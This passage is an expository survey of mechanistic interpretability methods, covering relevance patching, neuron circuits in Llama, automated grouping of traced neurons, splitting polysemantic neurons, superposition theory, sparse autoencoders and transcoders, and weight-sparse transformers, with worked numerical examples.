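ReLU is easy to trace because it multiplies its input by either 1 or 0. Most language models use smooth functions instead, and for these ordinary gradients can be badly misleading, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input rather than how the input produced the output. Llama, for example, uses SiLU, which multiplies a number z by a factor σ(z) between 0 and 1. At z = −2, the factor is about 0.119, so the output is about −0.238. The slope there is about −0.091, so multiplying the input by the slope gives a contribution of about +0.18, which is positive even though the output is negative.

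Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, propose a way round this. RelP, short for relevance patching, treats the factor 0.119 as a fixed number, so the contribution is 0.119 × −2 = −0.238, exactly the output. The full procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the input as usual and record all the activations.
2. Choose a target, such as a neuron's activation or the model's score for a possible next token (its logit).
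3. Replace each nonlinear operation with multiplication by the factor it applied on this input.
4. Work backwards from the target through the weights and the fixed factors to get a gradient for every unit, halving it wherever two signals multiply each other.
5. Multiply each unit's gradient by its activation.

A transformer's weights alone don't give a complete explanation, because the effects of normalisation and attention vary from text to text. On a single text, the divisor in each normalisation step and the proportions in which each attention head combines information from different tokens are known, and RelP holds them fixed at those values.

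In the earlier example, one neuron is active on "Paris" and a later neuron responds six words further on. Suppose the first neuron has an activation of 4, an attention head gives "Paris" 0.3 of its attention from the later position, the connection through the head's matrices is 1.5, and normalisation multiplies the result by 0.5. The first neuron then contributes 4 × 0.3 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.9 to the later neuron's weighted sum. Of these four factors, we could know only the 1.5 from the weights alone.

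Because the attention proportions are fixed, the scores measure what a head carried from "Paris" but not why it attended to "Paris".

### Halving where two signals multiply

In Llama and many other current models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums, so crediting each sum with its value times its gradient counts the product twice. Suppose the sums are 2 and 3, so their product is 6. The gradient of the product with respect to the first sum is 3, so that sum gets a credit of 2 × 3 = 6. The gradient with respect to the second is 2, so it gets 3 × 2 = 6. The credits add up to 12 instead of 6. Halving both gradients reduces each credit to 3, and the total to 6.

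Without the halving, each MLP block on a path would double the path's score. A path through three blocks would get 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times its proper score, so early neurons would look far more important than late ones.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a half is the right correction. With the SiLU factor fixed, doubling a neuron's input doubles both of its sums and so quadruples its activation. For any such function, a theorem of Euler's implies that the inputs times their gradients add up to twice the output. Halving these products therefore makes the scores add up to the target, as in the earlier examples. The equal split is a convention, though, since scores of 1 and 5 would also add up to 6.

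### Checking the scores against interventions

The direct way to measure a unit's effect is to replace its activation with the value it has on a different input, rerun the rest of the model and see how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every unit. RelP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score all the units.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with ordinary gradients on sentences such as "After Ben and Anna went to the shop, Ben gave a book to", where the next word should be "Anna". They used 100 pairs of prompts in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, scores based on ordinary gradients had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects, while RelP's scores had a correlation of 0.956. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

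These tests scored whole MLP blocks at each position, not single neurons. Arora and colleagues, who had developed the method at the same time, were the first to use it on individual neurons and the connections between them.

### Subject-verb agreement in Llama

Arora and colleagues' main test used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, "The parents" should be followed by "are", and "The parent" by "is". In harder cases, other words separate the subject from the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does" instead of "do". They used four kinds of sentence, each with 300 pairs for finding the relevant neurons and 40 more for testing them.

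The two sentences in a pair differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural. The researchers took the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one and computed the gradient of this difference with respect to each neuron's activation. They then multiplied the gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences. A neuron that is equally active on both scores zero, even if it strongly affects the output.

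They then took the neurons with the highest scores as the circuit and measured how well it accounted for the model's behaviour. Let m be the average logit difference. They compared the whole model with three altered versions, in which they replaced some neurons' activations with their averages over a dataset:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing intact)

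completeness = (m with everything except the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the whole model − m with nothing intact)

Suppose the whole model's logit difference is 5, and it drops to 1 when every neuron is set to its average. If the logit difference is 4.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If it is 1.2 with only the circuit removed, completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model should not be able to perform the task without it.

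With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures. This is a tiny share of Llama's 458,752 neurons, and the number of distinct neurons may be even smaller, because the count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units.

Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, which are the coordinates that an MLP block adds to the residual stream. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, while each MLP output mixes the effects of many neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they were because they used MLP outputs.

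The usual alternative to neurons is the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). With integrated gradients, an older scoring method, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP closed that gap, and it needs only one backward pass. Integrated gradients needs ten, because it averages the gradient over ten points between the two activations in a pair. Neurons also have the advantage of being the model's own units. An SAE reproduces a layer's activations only approximately, so circuits built from its latents may need an extra term for the error.

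Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had reported a very different result for Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. About 100 SAE latents explained most of its behaviour on subject-verb agreement, while explaining half took roughly 1,500 neurons. The gap between neurons and SAEs therefore depends on the model and on which numbers count as neurons. Arora and colleagues did find the same advantage of neuron activations over MLP outputs in two Gemma 2 models.

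RelP's advantage also varies. On a standard benchmark of five tasks, which scores attention heads and MLP blocks instead of neurons, RelP and a method based on ordinary gradients both had an average error of 0.08 in Llama.

### A circuit of 18 neurons

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used RelP scores more cautiously, as a source of hypotheses that they checked by intervening on the neurons. They tested Pythia-1B on sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is". They started mainly from the neurons with the highest RelP scores, added a few by hand, and removed any that made no difference, which left 18 neurons and one attention head.

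Ten neurons in the circuit act at the subject. They mostly add a signal for plural nouns, since they are about as inactive on singular nouns as on other words. The attention head carries this signal to the end of the phrase, where eight more neurons affect the choice of verb, some in favour of the correct form and some against it.

The whole model preferred the correct verb by 3.48 in log probability. When Yao and colleagues set the circuit to its average activations, this preference fell by 78%, to 0.76. When they gave the circuit the activations it has on the opposite sentence ("The keys to the cabinet"), the preference became −2.29. A complete reversal would have been −3.48, so the swap produced 83% of the full change. They regard the circuit as only part of the mechanism, because a second attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry part of the signal.

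However, neurons are not always the better choice for tracing. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, also built useful graphs from neurons, and used one to find neurons related to apology and distress in Gemma 3 27B. But when they allowed 10 to 100 active units per token, some transcoders captured more of the model's computation than neurons did.

### Contributions from one neuron to another

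The scores so far measure each neuron's contribution to the output. To explain a neuron in the middle of the network, we can make that neuron the target instead:

contribution of s to t = activation of s × gradient of t with respect to s

This calculation has two versions. One counts every path from s to t, including those through neurons in between. The other blocks the paths through intermediate MLP blocks and leaves only the direct effect.

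The direct and total contributions can even have opposite signs, as in the earlier example with a direct connection of +1 and an intermediate neuron whose connection is −2. If the upstream activation is 3, the direct contribution is +3 and the total contribution is 3 − 6 = −3. Both figures are valid, but a diagram that includes the intermediate neuron should use the direct contribution, because the −6 already appears on that neuron's own connection.

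Arora and colleagues tested both versions on subject-verb agreement. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and kept only the strongest of the up to 500,000 possible connections between them. Direct contributions worked best, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections. This supports the connection scores, but a diagram with that many connections is too large for a person to read.

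They also considered how much the later neuron mattered to the output when deciding which connections to keep. Suppose neuron s accounts for 1.5 of neuron t's activation of 3, and t contributes 0.8 to the output. Half of t's activation came from s, so the connection is credited with half of t's contribution, or 0.4. A large contribution to a neuron that has no effect on the output would score zero. This weighting makes sense for explaining the output, but someone who wanted to explain neuron t itself would use the 1.5.

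### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Grammatical agreement needs only one piece of information to travel from the subject to the verb. Arora and colleagues also traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had used transcoders to find units for both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arora and colleagues looked for neurons corresponding to these steps in a different model.

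In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, they traced back from the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the total. They excluded 12 neurons that are always active and turned up in every circuit. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. Using the automatic descriptions by Choi and colleagues, they picked out 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: Dallas, state, Texas, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

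They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that matched their supposed role, while the "state" group didn't change it. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model answered with the capital of a different state, as we'd expect if these neurons supply the state and other neurons turn a state into its capital.

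Some caution is needed because the researchers chose the 23 neurons based on their descriptions and selected one multiplier for each group. A broader test with a single neuron is less open to this objection. The researchers varied the activation of neuron 8079 in layer 23, which had the highest contribution in the "say a capital" group, between zero and twice its original value on 50 questions about different cities. In most cases, this switched the model's top answer between the capital and the state, such as Austin and Texas.

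Choi and colleagues' description of this neuron, the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals, describes well when the neuron is active. The trace and the intervention show that, on these questions, the model also depends on the neuron to get from the state to the capital.

### Describing neurons by their traces

Sorting 257 neurons by hand is slow and relies heavily on the researchers' judgement. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the process with *ADAG*, a system that starts from a RelP trace, groups the neurons and describes each group in words.

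For each neuron on each input, the system calculates a two-part profile. The input attributions divide the neuron's activation among the tokens of the text. The output contributions give the neuron's effect on each of the most likely next tokens. For example, a neuron in the Dallas circuit might get most of its input attribution from "Dallas" and have positive output contributions to "Austin" and "Texas".

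ADAG then compares neurons in pairs. It calculates the similarity of their input attributions and that of their output contributions, sets negative similarities to zero, and combines the two with the harmonic mean, which is low if either number is low. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 but an output similarity of 0.1, their combined similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same word but push the answer in opposite directions therefore tend to end up in different groups. If they were in the same group, their effects would cancel out in any test of the group as a whole.

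The descriptions come from applying the explain-and-simulate procedure to the groups' profiles instead of to activations. Each group gets one description for its input attributions and another for its output contributions.

On eight groups that people assembled for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions of input attributions scored 0.774 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.779. For output contributions, the automatic descriptions scored 0.812 and the expert's 0.648. The comparison somewhat favours the system because its scores are for the best of 20 attempts. For output contributions, the same language model also wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, so it may have predicted better from its own kind of wording. Although the averages for input attributions were close, the expert's description scored 0.665 on the "say Austin" group and the system's scored 0.437.

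The researchers then ran the whole system on the capitals questions, with 64 groups. They set each group to zero in turn. For the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%, and most groups hardly affected this. Three had revealing effects:

- Without a group that ADAG labelled "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%.
- Without the "Dallas Texas" group, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.
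- Without a group that works against southern capitals, "Austin" rose to 98.4%.

The first of these groups had the same effect on other questions. Removing it changed the answer from "Sacramento" to "California", at 87.1%. On a question about a city in Georgia, the model leaned towards the wrong answer, "Georgia", even when most groups were missing. It switched to "Atlanta" when the researchers removed a group labelled "state name bias", which showed that the trace had located neurons that contributed to the mistake.

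The same system can trace bad behaviour to particular words in a prompt. In one known case, a user who has lost track of their pills complains that the model gives "ridiculous" advice, and the model responded with dangerous medical advice in 28% of 50 attempts. ADAG traced 13 neurons to the word "pills", and these steered the model towards safe answers. Setting them to zero raised the rate of harmful answers to 88%. Doubling the activations of 23 neurons that responded to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Both changes also made incoherent answers more common, especially the first, which raised their rate from 5% to 21%.

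### How far back does a neuron's input come from?

Short excerpts leave out any earlier text that a neuron depends on, and input attributions can show how much this matters at each depth.

ADAG sampled 128 random neurons from each layer of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It searched the first 128 tokens of each of 1,000 web documents for the 20 places where each neuron was most active, separately for positive and negative activations. For each place, it calculated how much of the input attribution went to the nearest tokens.

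The preceding eight tokens explained the neurons well only in the first three layers, and explained them less and less in later layers. The model has 32 layers, so for most of its neurons, a short excerpt around the strongest activation is likely to omit part of the explanation.

These shares exclude the marker at the start of every text. In later layers, this marker receives most of the attribution, probably because attention heads often attend to it when there is no useful information to move from other tokens. Including it would have made later neurons seem even more dependent on distant tokens, for a reason that has little to do with the text. The documents were also only 128 tokens long, so the test could not detect dependence over longer distances.

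The result fits the architecture, since only attention brings in information from other positions, and a first-layer neuron comes after one round of attention, compared with twenty for a neuron in the twentieth layer. Even so, a first-layer neuron can depend on distant text, as neuron 704 in GPT-2 Small does. The finding for Llama's first three layers is an average over many neurons, so it may not hold for each one.

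### What a trace adds to a label

A label such as "Texas" summarises the inputs on which a neuron is active, while a trace explains one of those activations. The trace identifies the upstream neurons involved, the words at which they were active and how much each raised or lowered the activation. Two inputs that fit the same label can have different traces. An input that doesn't fit the label also has a trace, as the fur and clock do for the wheel detector.

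Sometimes the trace reveals a role that the neuron's label misses. Arora and colleagues traced Llama's neurons on 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. The automatic description of the negative activations of neuron 10677 in layer 21 is about the word "and" before lists. But on the addition problems, the neuron contributes to the answer when the sum ends in 1. If we pick one problem whose sum ends in 1 and another whose sum doesn't, the neuron's contribution is higher for the first problem 99.9% of the time. Arithmetic is rare in ordinary text, so the texts that activate the neuron most didn't show this role.

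A trace holds only for the inputs traced. Tracing the neuron on the addition problems doesn't show what it does in a sentence with a list. A trace also gives no score to an inactive neuron. In the Irish setter example, ReLU(s − t), the spaniel signal t contributes nothing on a photograph of a setter alone, so the trace doesn't show that a spaniel would lower the activation.

Averaging over many inputs only partly helps. In Ameisen and colleagues' average contributions, the inputs that count most are those on which the later unit is strongly active, and anything that suppresses the unit tends to be absent on those inputs. They acknowledge that their averages handle inhibition badly. A tiny weight can also rank highly in the averages if the two units it connects are often active together.

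Researchers have to test whether a trace applies more widely. Yao and colleagues found their circuit of 18 neurons using sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "to the cabinet", then tested it on other sentences. Removing the circuit reduced the preference for the correct verb by 76% to 86% in sentences with relative clauses, about as much as in the original sentences, and by 73% in 80 sentences from Wikipedia. But the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb, even though the grammatical rule is the same.

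A trace can also go out of date as training continues. Early in training, when Pythia-1B had just learned agreement, two attention heads in its last layer carried almost all the information about number. By the end, a head two layers earlier had become the main route, and many of the neurons had switched to it. The model got 99.0% of the test pairs right early on and 94.8% at the end, so there was little sign in its behaviour that the mechanism had changed.

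## What if the upstream neurons have mixed meanings themselves?

Suppose a trace shows that most of a neuron's activation came from upstream neurons 12 and 40. If neuron 12 responds only to dogs and neuron 40 only to snow, the trace is a useful explanation. But if neuron 12 responds to dogs, clocks and wine glasses, and neuron 40 to snow, keyboards and mazes, we now have two puzzling neurons to explain instead of one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives this as a reason to look for units other than single neurons, and much of the field has done so.

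The objection is serious, but a combination of mixed neurons can be clearer than any neuron in it. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, imagine one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Only car wheels activate both, so a later neuron with a suitable threshold can use the pair to detect cars. (Like the wheel detector g, it can be fooled. A cat's ear next to a dumbbell would also activate both neurons.)

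### Splitting a neuron by what activates it

If dogs and mazes both activate a neuron, they probably do so through different upstream neurons. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, use this to split the neuron into several "virtual" neurons:

1. Collect the 100 images that activate the neuron most.
2. For each image, calculate how much every neuron one layer back contributed, as its activation times the gradient.
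3. Sort these lists of contributions into groups with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres and assigns each list to the nearest one.
4. Treat each group as a virtual neuron. A new image belongs to the virtual neuron whose centre is closest to the image's own list.

The method can work even if the upstream neurons have mixed meanings. Suppose dogs activate upstream neurons 1 and 2, while mazes activate 2 and 3. If each active neuron contributes 1, the lists of contributions are (1, 1, 0) for dogs and (0, 1, 1) for mazes. These are easy to tell apart even though neuron 2 responds to both. The method fails if the lists are identical, as they are for the two kinds of picture that activate g.

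Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the second-to-last layer of three ResNet image classifiers. It split one neuron into one for hairy dogs and one for mazes, another into printed letters and orcas, and a third into badgers and the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. To evaluate the groups, they cropped each image to the part that affected the neuron and compared the crops using CLIP. PURE separated the crops better than an earlier method, which clusters the activations of the neuron's whole layer. It did almost as well as clustering the crops directly by appearance with DINOv2, a large image model.

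The earlier method does worse because a layer's activations reflect everything in the picture. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, a boat or an aeroplane in the picture changes the layer's activations but has little effect on the contributions to that neuron.

In ResNet-50, splitting made a large difference for only a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 neurons, so most of the others may already have had one main meaning. The researchers usually asked for two groups, which was too few for some neurons. At least one seemed to have three meanings.

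PURE and CLIP disagree about neuron 271, which responds to toy windmills and to dogs. CLIP puts these in separate groups, but the upstream contributions are similar for both, apparently because the neuron responds to triangular shapes, including dogs' ears. This suggests that the neuron is less polysemantic than its top images make it look. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the aim should be to separate images that look different to us or images that the network treats differently. If we want to know how the neuron works, we should separate images that the network treats differently.

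*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) does something similar for language models. Its method multiplies each coordinate of an MLP block's input by the neuron's weight for that coordinate, then clusters the resulting vectors. It sets a distance at which clusters merge instead of choosing the number of clusters in advance. This gives a hierarchy in which related meanings can be close together. One weakness is that rotating the residual stream could change the clusters, even though it doesn't change the neuron's behaviour.

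PURE's virtual neurons only sort images, so researchers cannot adjust one and see what happens. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) builds the split into the network. It also clusters the upstream contributions, but with an algorithm that finds the number of groups itself, and then divides the neuron's weights among the groups. If an upstream neuron matters clearly more to some groups than to the rest, those groups get its whole weight. Otherwise all the groups share it equally.

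For example, a neuron might have weights of 2, 3 and 1 on three upstream neurons and a bias of −1. The first upstream neuron matters most on dog images, the second on ocean images, and the third equally on both. The dog part gets the weights 2, 0 and 0.5, the ocean part gets 0, 3 and 0.5, and each gets half of the bias. If the upstream activations are 1, 0 and 1, the original neuron's pre-activation is 2 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 2. The dog part gives 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 and the ocean part gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the two parts add up to the original value.

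The parts always add up to the original pre-activation, so the network's output doesn't change. Bağcı and colleagues present this as the main advantage over methods that only approximate the network. The property is useful, but any division of the weights would have it, even a random one, so it doesn't show that the parts are meaningful. The evidence for that comes from separate scores that measure how coherent each part's images are. In several image models, including DINOv2, these scores matched or beat those of rival methods.

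Splitting the neuron does not fully answer the objection, because the parts still depend on mixed upstream neurons. If the first upstream neuron in the example also responds to clocks, a clock will raise the dog part too.

### Codes spread over several neurons

Perhaps upstream neurons should be read in groups rather than one at a time. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) propose that a layer assigns each feature a code, which is a set of neurons. Each neuron in the code receives, through its weights, everything needed to compute the feature, and computes it separately from the others. They call this feature channel coding. A neuron can belong to the codes of several features, which makes it polysemantic.

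For example, a small network might have four inputs, each 0 or 1, and represent two features. Neurons N₁ and N₂ encode the feature "x₁ and x₂", and neurons N₂ and N₃ encode the feature "x₃ and x₄".

N₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
N₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 1)
N₃ = ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1)

The next layer can detect the first feature with ReLU(N₁ + N₂ − 1) and the second with ReLU(N₂ + N₃ − 1).

| Inputs that are 1 | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ | "x₁ and x₂" | "x₃ and x₄" |
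|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₃, x₄ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁, x₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁, x₃, x₄ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 (wrong) | 2 |

N₂ has the same activation in the first three rows, so it shows which pair is present only when read together with its neighbours. The last row is a false alarm because x₁ adds to a neuron that the other feature has already activated. Longer codes make such errors less likely because each feature depends less on any one neuron.

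Adler and colleagues found that ordinary training produces codes like these. They trained a network with 16 inputs, one layer of 16 neurons and a single output to report whether both inputs in any of eight pairs were 1. Among the neurons that raise the output, the two inputs in a pair had almost identical weights. For instance, inputs 3 and 11, which formed a pair, had positive weights on the same six neurons, while inputs 3 and 4, from different pairs, shared only two such neurons. Neuron 4 belonged to the codes of four pairs. Some neurons instead lowered the output when inputs from different pairs were active, which helped cancel the false signal.

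The researchers could work out which inputs formed pairs without running the network. They ignored the signs of the first-layer weights and matched each input with the one whose weights were most similar. With enough training data, this recovered nearly every pair.

This network is another case of polysemanticity without superposition. It had twice as many neurons as pairs, enough for each pair to have its own neuron, but it used overlapping codes anyway. Adler and colleagues suspect that this is because far more solutions use overlapping codes, so training is more likely to find one.

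In a harder task, the network had 32 inputs and had to detect combinations of four. Errors began to appear when there were about as many combinations as neurons. A rough count explains why. Take j neurons, ℓ inputs and k combinations. About half the neurons raise the output, and about half the weights into those are positive, which leaves jℓ/4 positive weights. Placing a combination on one neuron uses four of them, so each combination gets about

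jℓ/(16k)

neurons on average. With 32 neurons, inputs and combinations, that is 2. The trained networks came very close to this figure, and they started making errors when the average fell below about 1.5 to 2.

The codes also contain more detail than the output. Adler and colleagues trained another network to detect whether a row of 128 zeros and ones contained four consecutive ones. They read the codes from the weights and used them to interpret the neurons' activations. In 82.6% of tests, this gave the exact position of every such run, although the network was trained only to output yes or no.

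Sometimes the decoded features were not the ones the researchers expected. They trained a network to check that every pair of inputs contained at least one 1, and expected it to have a feature for each pair that passed. Instead, it detected pairs in which both inputs were 0 and lowered the output when it found one. The two methods are logically equivalent, but someone who looked only for the expected features would have missed the ones the network used.

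All of this evidence comes from small networks with one layer of neurons between input and output, mostly trained on logical formulas. For deeper networks, Adler and colleagues propose treating each layer's weights as two steps, one that decodes the previous layer's features and one that encodes new features. This worked when they scrambled the inputs with a known embedding before the first layer. Continuing past the first layer of neurons requires inferring which features those neurons represent, which Adler and colleagues say remains a significant challenge.

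### How many active features can a layer keep apart?

Decoding is possible only if the overlap hasn't destroyed the information. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves conditions under which the information survives. Its model has n features, each either active or inactive, and d neurons, where d is less than n. Each feature has a direction, and the layer's activations are the sum of the active features' directions. For each feature, the decoder takes the dot product of the activations and the feature's direction, adds a constant and applies ReLU. Decoding succeeds if the result is above zero for every active feature and zero for the rest.

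Take 50 features and 25 neurons. It is possible to choose 50 directions of length 1 so that the product of any two is either 1/7 or −1/7. An active feature then gets 1 from itself and at worst −1/7 from every other active feature. An inactive feature gets at most 1/7 from each active one. With three active features,

lowest score of an active feature = 1 − 2/7 = 5/7
highest score of an inactive feature = 3/7

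so a threshold between the two always separates them. With four, both numbers are 4/7, and some combinations can no longer be separated. The guaranteed limit is therefore three. However, most combinations are not the worst case, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues show an example in which the decoder correctly recovers six active features.

The same difference appears in larger layers. In a layer with d neurons and n features, the number of active features that can always be recovered grows like √d if the directions are well chosen. If the active features are random, the number that can be recovered with high probability grows like d/log n. For 10,000 neurons and a million features, these formulas give about 100 and 700, ignoring constants that make the second figure smaller in practice.

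So a layer of thoroughly mixed neurons can still represent a definite set of features, as long as only a few are active at once. But the decoder in these proofs is given every feature's direction, whereas researchers have to find the directions in a trained network. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that features can be read out of a layer, but they don't show how the next layer computes new features from them, which an upstream explanation needs to describe.

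### Replacing the neurons

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to learn the directions from data. If h is the list of a layer's activations, an SAE computes

u = ReLU(Wh + b)
ĥ = Vu

The list u is much longer than h, and each number in u is the activation of one SAE unit, or latent. Training adjusts W, b and V so that ĥ is close to h while only a few numbers in u are above zero. This is meant to give each unit a single meaning.

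A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so it can replace the neurons instead of only describing their activations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) studies the Qwen-3 language models using transcoders with 163,840 units per layer. Cross-layer transcoders read the input of one MLP block and help predict the outputs of both that block and later ones.

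Researchers connect the units in an attribution graph. Each point is a unit that is active on a given text, and each line shows how much one unit contributed to another. The arithmetic is the same as for neurons, but the units should be easier to label. *Circuit Insights* (2025) explains that this arithmetic separates a part that depends on the text from a part that depends only on the transcoder's weights.

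This has several drawbacks. The first is reconstruction error, because ĥ is never exactly h. Whatever the SAE or transcoder fails to reproduce has no labelled unit, but the model may still use it.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this in an image classifier by making the SAE part of the network. Later layers receive only the SAE's reconstruction, so nothing bypasses the labelled units. The network also uses a special type of layer whose contributions add up exactly. In one example, a unit for the colour yellow supplies 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The explanation is complete, but it applies to a network built for the purpose, not to an existing one.

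The second cost is that the set of units depends on how many the researcher asks for. A wider SAE may split a unit for dogs into units for several breeds, and the method has no rule for how wide to make the SAE. Chan worries that wide SAEs might end up with units for individual pictures, which would be an extreme case of this splitting.

A unit can also be inactive on inputs that fit its label. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes a transcoder unit that is active on words such as "search", "looking" and "quest". Its description got perfect scores, but the unit was inactive on several other uses of those words in the same texts. The scoring compared the active examples with random text, so it was unlikely to test cases where the description applied but the unit was inactive.

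Units often have mixed meanings when they are weakly active, so the same paper tried restricting them to being either on or off. The mixed meanings came back in units that were active very often. The paper presents this as support for the idea that polysemanticity can't be eliminated. One failed attempt is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it is a reason not to assume that an SAE's units are monosemantic just because the method is meant to make them so.

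The third drawback is interference weights. A transcoder may have 163,840 units in a layer, while the residual stream has only a few thousand coordinates. The units' directions can't all be at right angles, so almost any two units in different layers have some connection. This would explain the large weights that Ameisen and colleagues found between unrelated units. These connections are in the weights, but they have no effect when the model processes ordinary text.

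One correction, called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), favours connections between units that are often active together. *Circuit Insights* reports that TWERA values can differ greatly from the original weights and depend on the dataset used to count how often units are active together. This dependence removes much of the reason for reading weights, which is that they are the same for every input.

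### Regions instead of neurons

Black and colleagues questioned whether neurons or directions are the right units for describing a network. On any input, each ReLU neuron is either on or off. The inputs that produce the same on-off pattern form a region with flat sides, called a polytope. Inside one region the network is linear, because no ReLU switches on or off.

The two-pixel network described at the start has two such regions. Its output is p − q where p is brighter and q − p where q is brighter.

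"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposes that groups of neighbouring regions of activation space have single meanings even where neurons and directions do not. The paper tests three predictions of this proposal, mainly on InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small.

- Small areas of activation space should be monosemantic. Most of the clusters they found were, including one for strings of DNA. This also worked when they clustered only the on-off patterns.
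- There should be more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. There were, and the difference grew in later layers. It was small, however, and an untrained network did not show it.
- If one multiplies a layer's activations by larger or smaller numbers, the network's answer should change where boundaries are dense. This was only partly true. When they scaled activations down, they did find a dense band of boundaries, but when they scaled them up, the answer often changed where boundaries were sparse.

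Black and colleagues were not sure that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so nobody can list them all. They also found directions that looked largely monosemantic across many regions, which weakens the case for abandoning directions. Regions are also poorly suited to explaining a single neuron, because each one specifies the state of every neuron in several layers, and we want a short account of the neurons that matter.

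### Training with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers changed the network instead of the unit of analysis. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron in such a model has few connections, so the list of upstream units that directly affect it is short and complete. The sparsity should also discourage superposition, because spreading a feature over many neurons takes many weights.

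They tested the models on simple tasks with two possible continuations and removed every part of the model that a task didn't need. One task was to close a string in code. The circuit left for this task had 12 units and 9 connections (single nonzero weights), and it was enough for near-perfect performance. Across the tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss.

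*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) went further and tried to explain single weights. It found explanations for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these models, far more than in ordinary ones. But it points out that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so having few nonzero weights doesn't guarantee that each has only one role.

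The main drawback of this approach is that it explains models deliberately trained in an inefficient way, with mostly zero weights. Someone who wants to know what a neuron in Llama does can't retrain Llama that way and assume that the new model works like the old one.

### Small circuits of mixed neurons

Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits in Llama could be about as small as SAE circuits. The neurons in a small circuit can still be polysemantic, so this result doesn't show that replacing them is unnecessary. Circuit size measures how many neurons matter for one task, not how many unrelated things each neuron responds to. The car-and-dog neuron k, for example, could belong to one tiny circuit for recognising cars and another for recognising dogs.

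Arora and colleagues' grammar test was also unlikely to reveal other meanings, because it left out anything a neuron did equally on the singular and plural sentences.

If we only want to explain one activation, a mixed upstream neuron such as k is often harmless, because we can trace back one more step to see whether a car or a dog activated it. The ambiguity matters when we try to generalise from one picture to others.

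Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the problem more directly by testing how well one could distinguish a unit's examples from those of other units in Gemma 3 4B. Neurons did about as well as transcoder units when the examples came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. As with the "bible" neurons, labels are most reliable for strong activations. A trace shows how active each upstream neuron was, which helps in judging how far to trust its label.

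They also found that transcoders often learn units that match individual neurons. They called a unit a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. Across 13 transcoders, neuron features made up roughly half of active units in late layers, and 82.8% in the largest Gemma 3 model. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its matching neuron. It may be a cleaner version of the neuron that leaves out many of the weaker activations.

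Neuron features were also more reproducible. When the researchers trained a transcoder with about 32,000 units twice from different random starting points, around 9,800 units had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the original network. This conclusion may be too strong, because in a transcoder with a million units, fewer than half of the matching units were neuron features.

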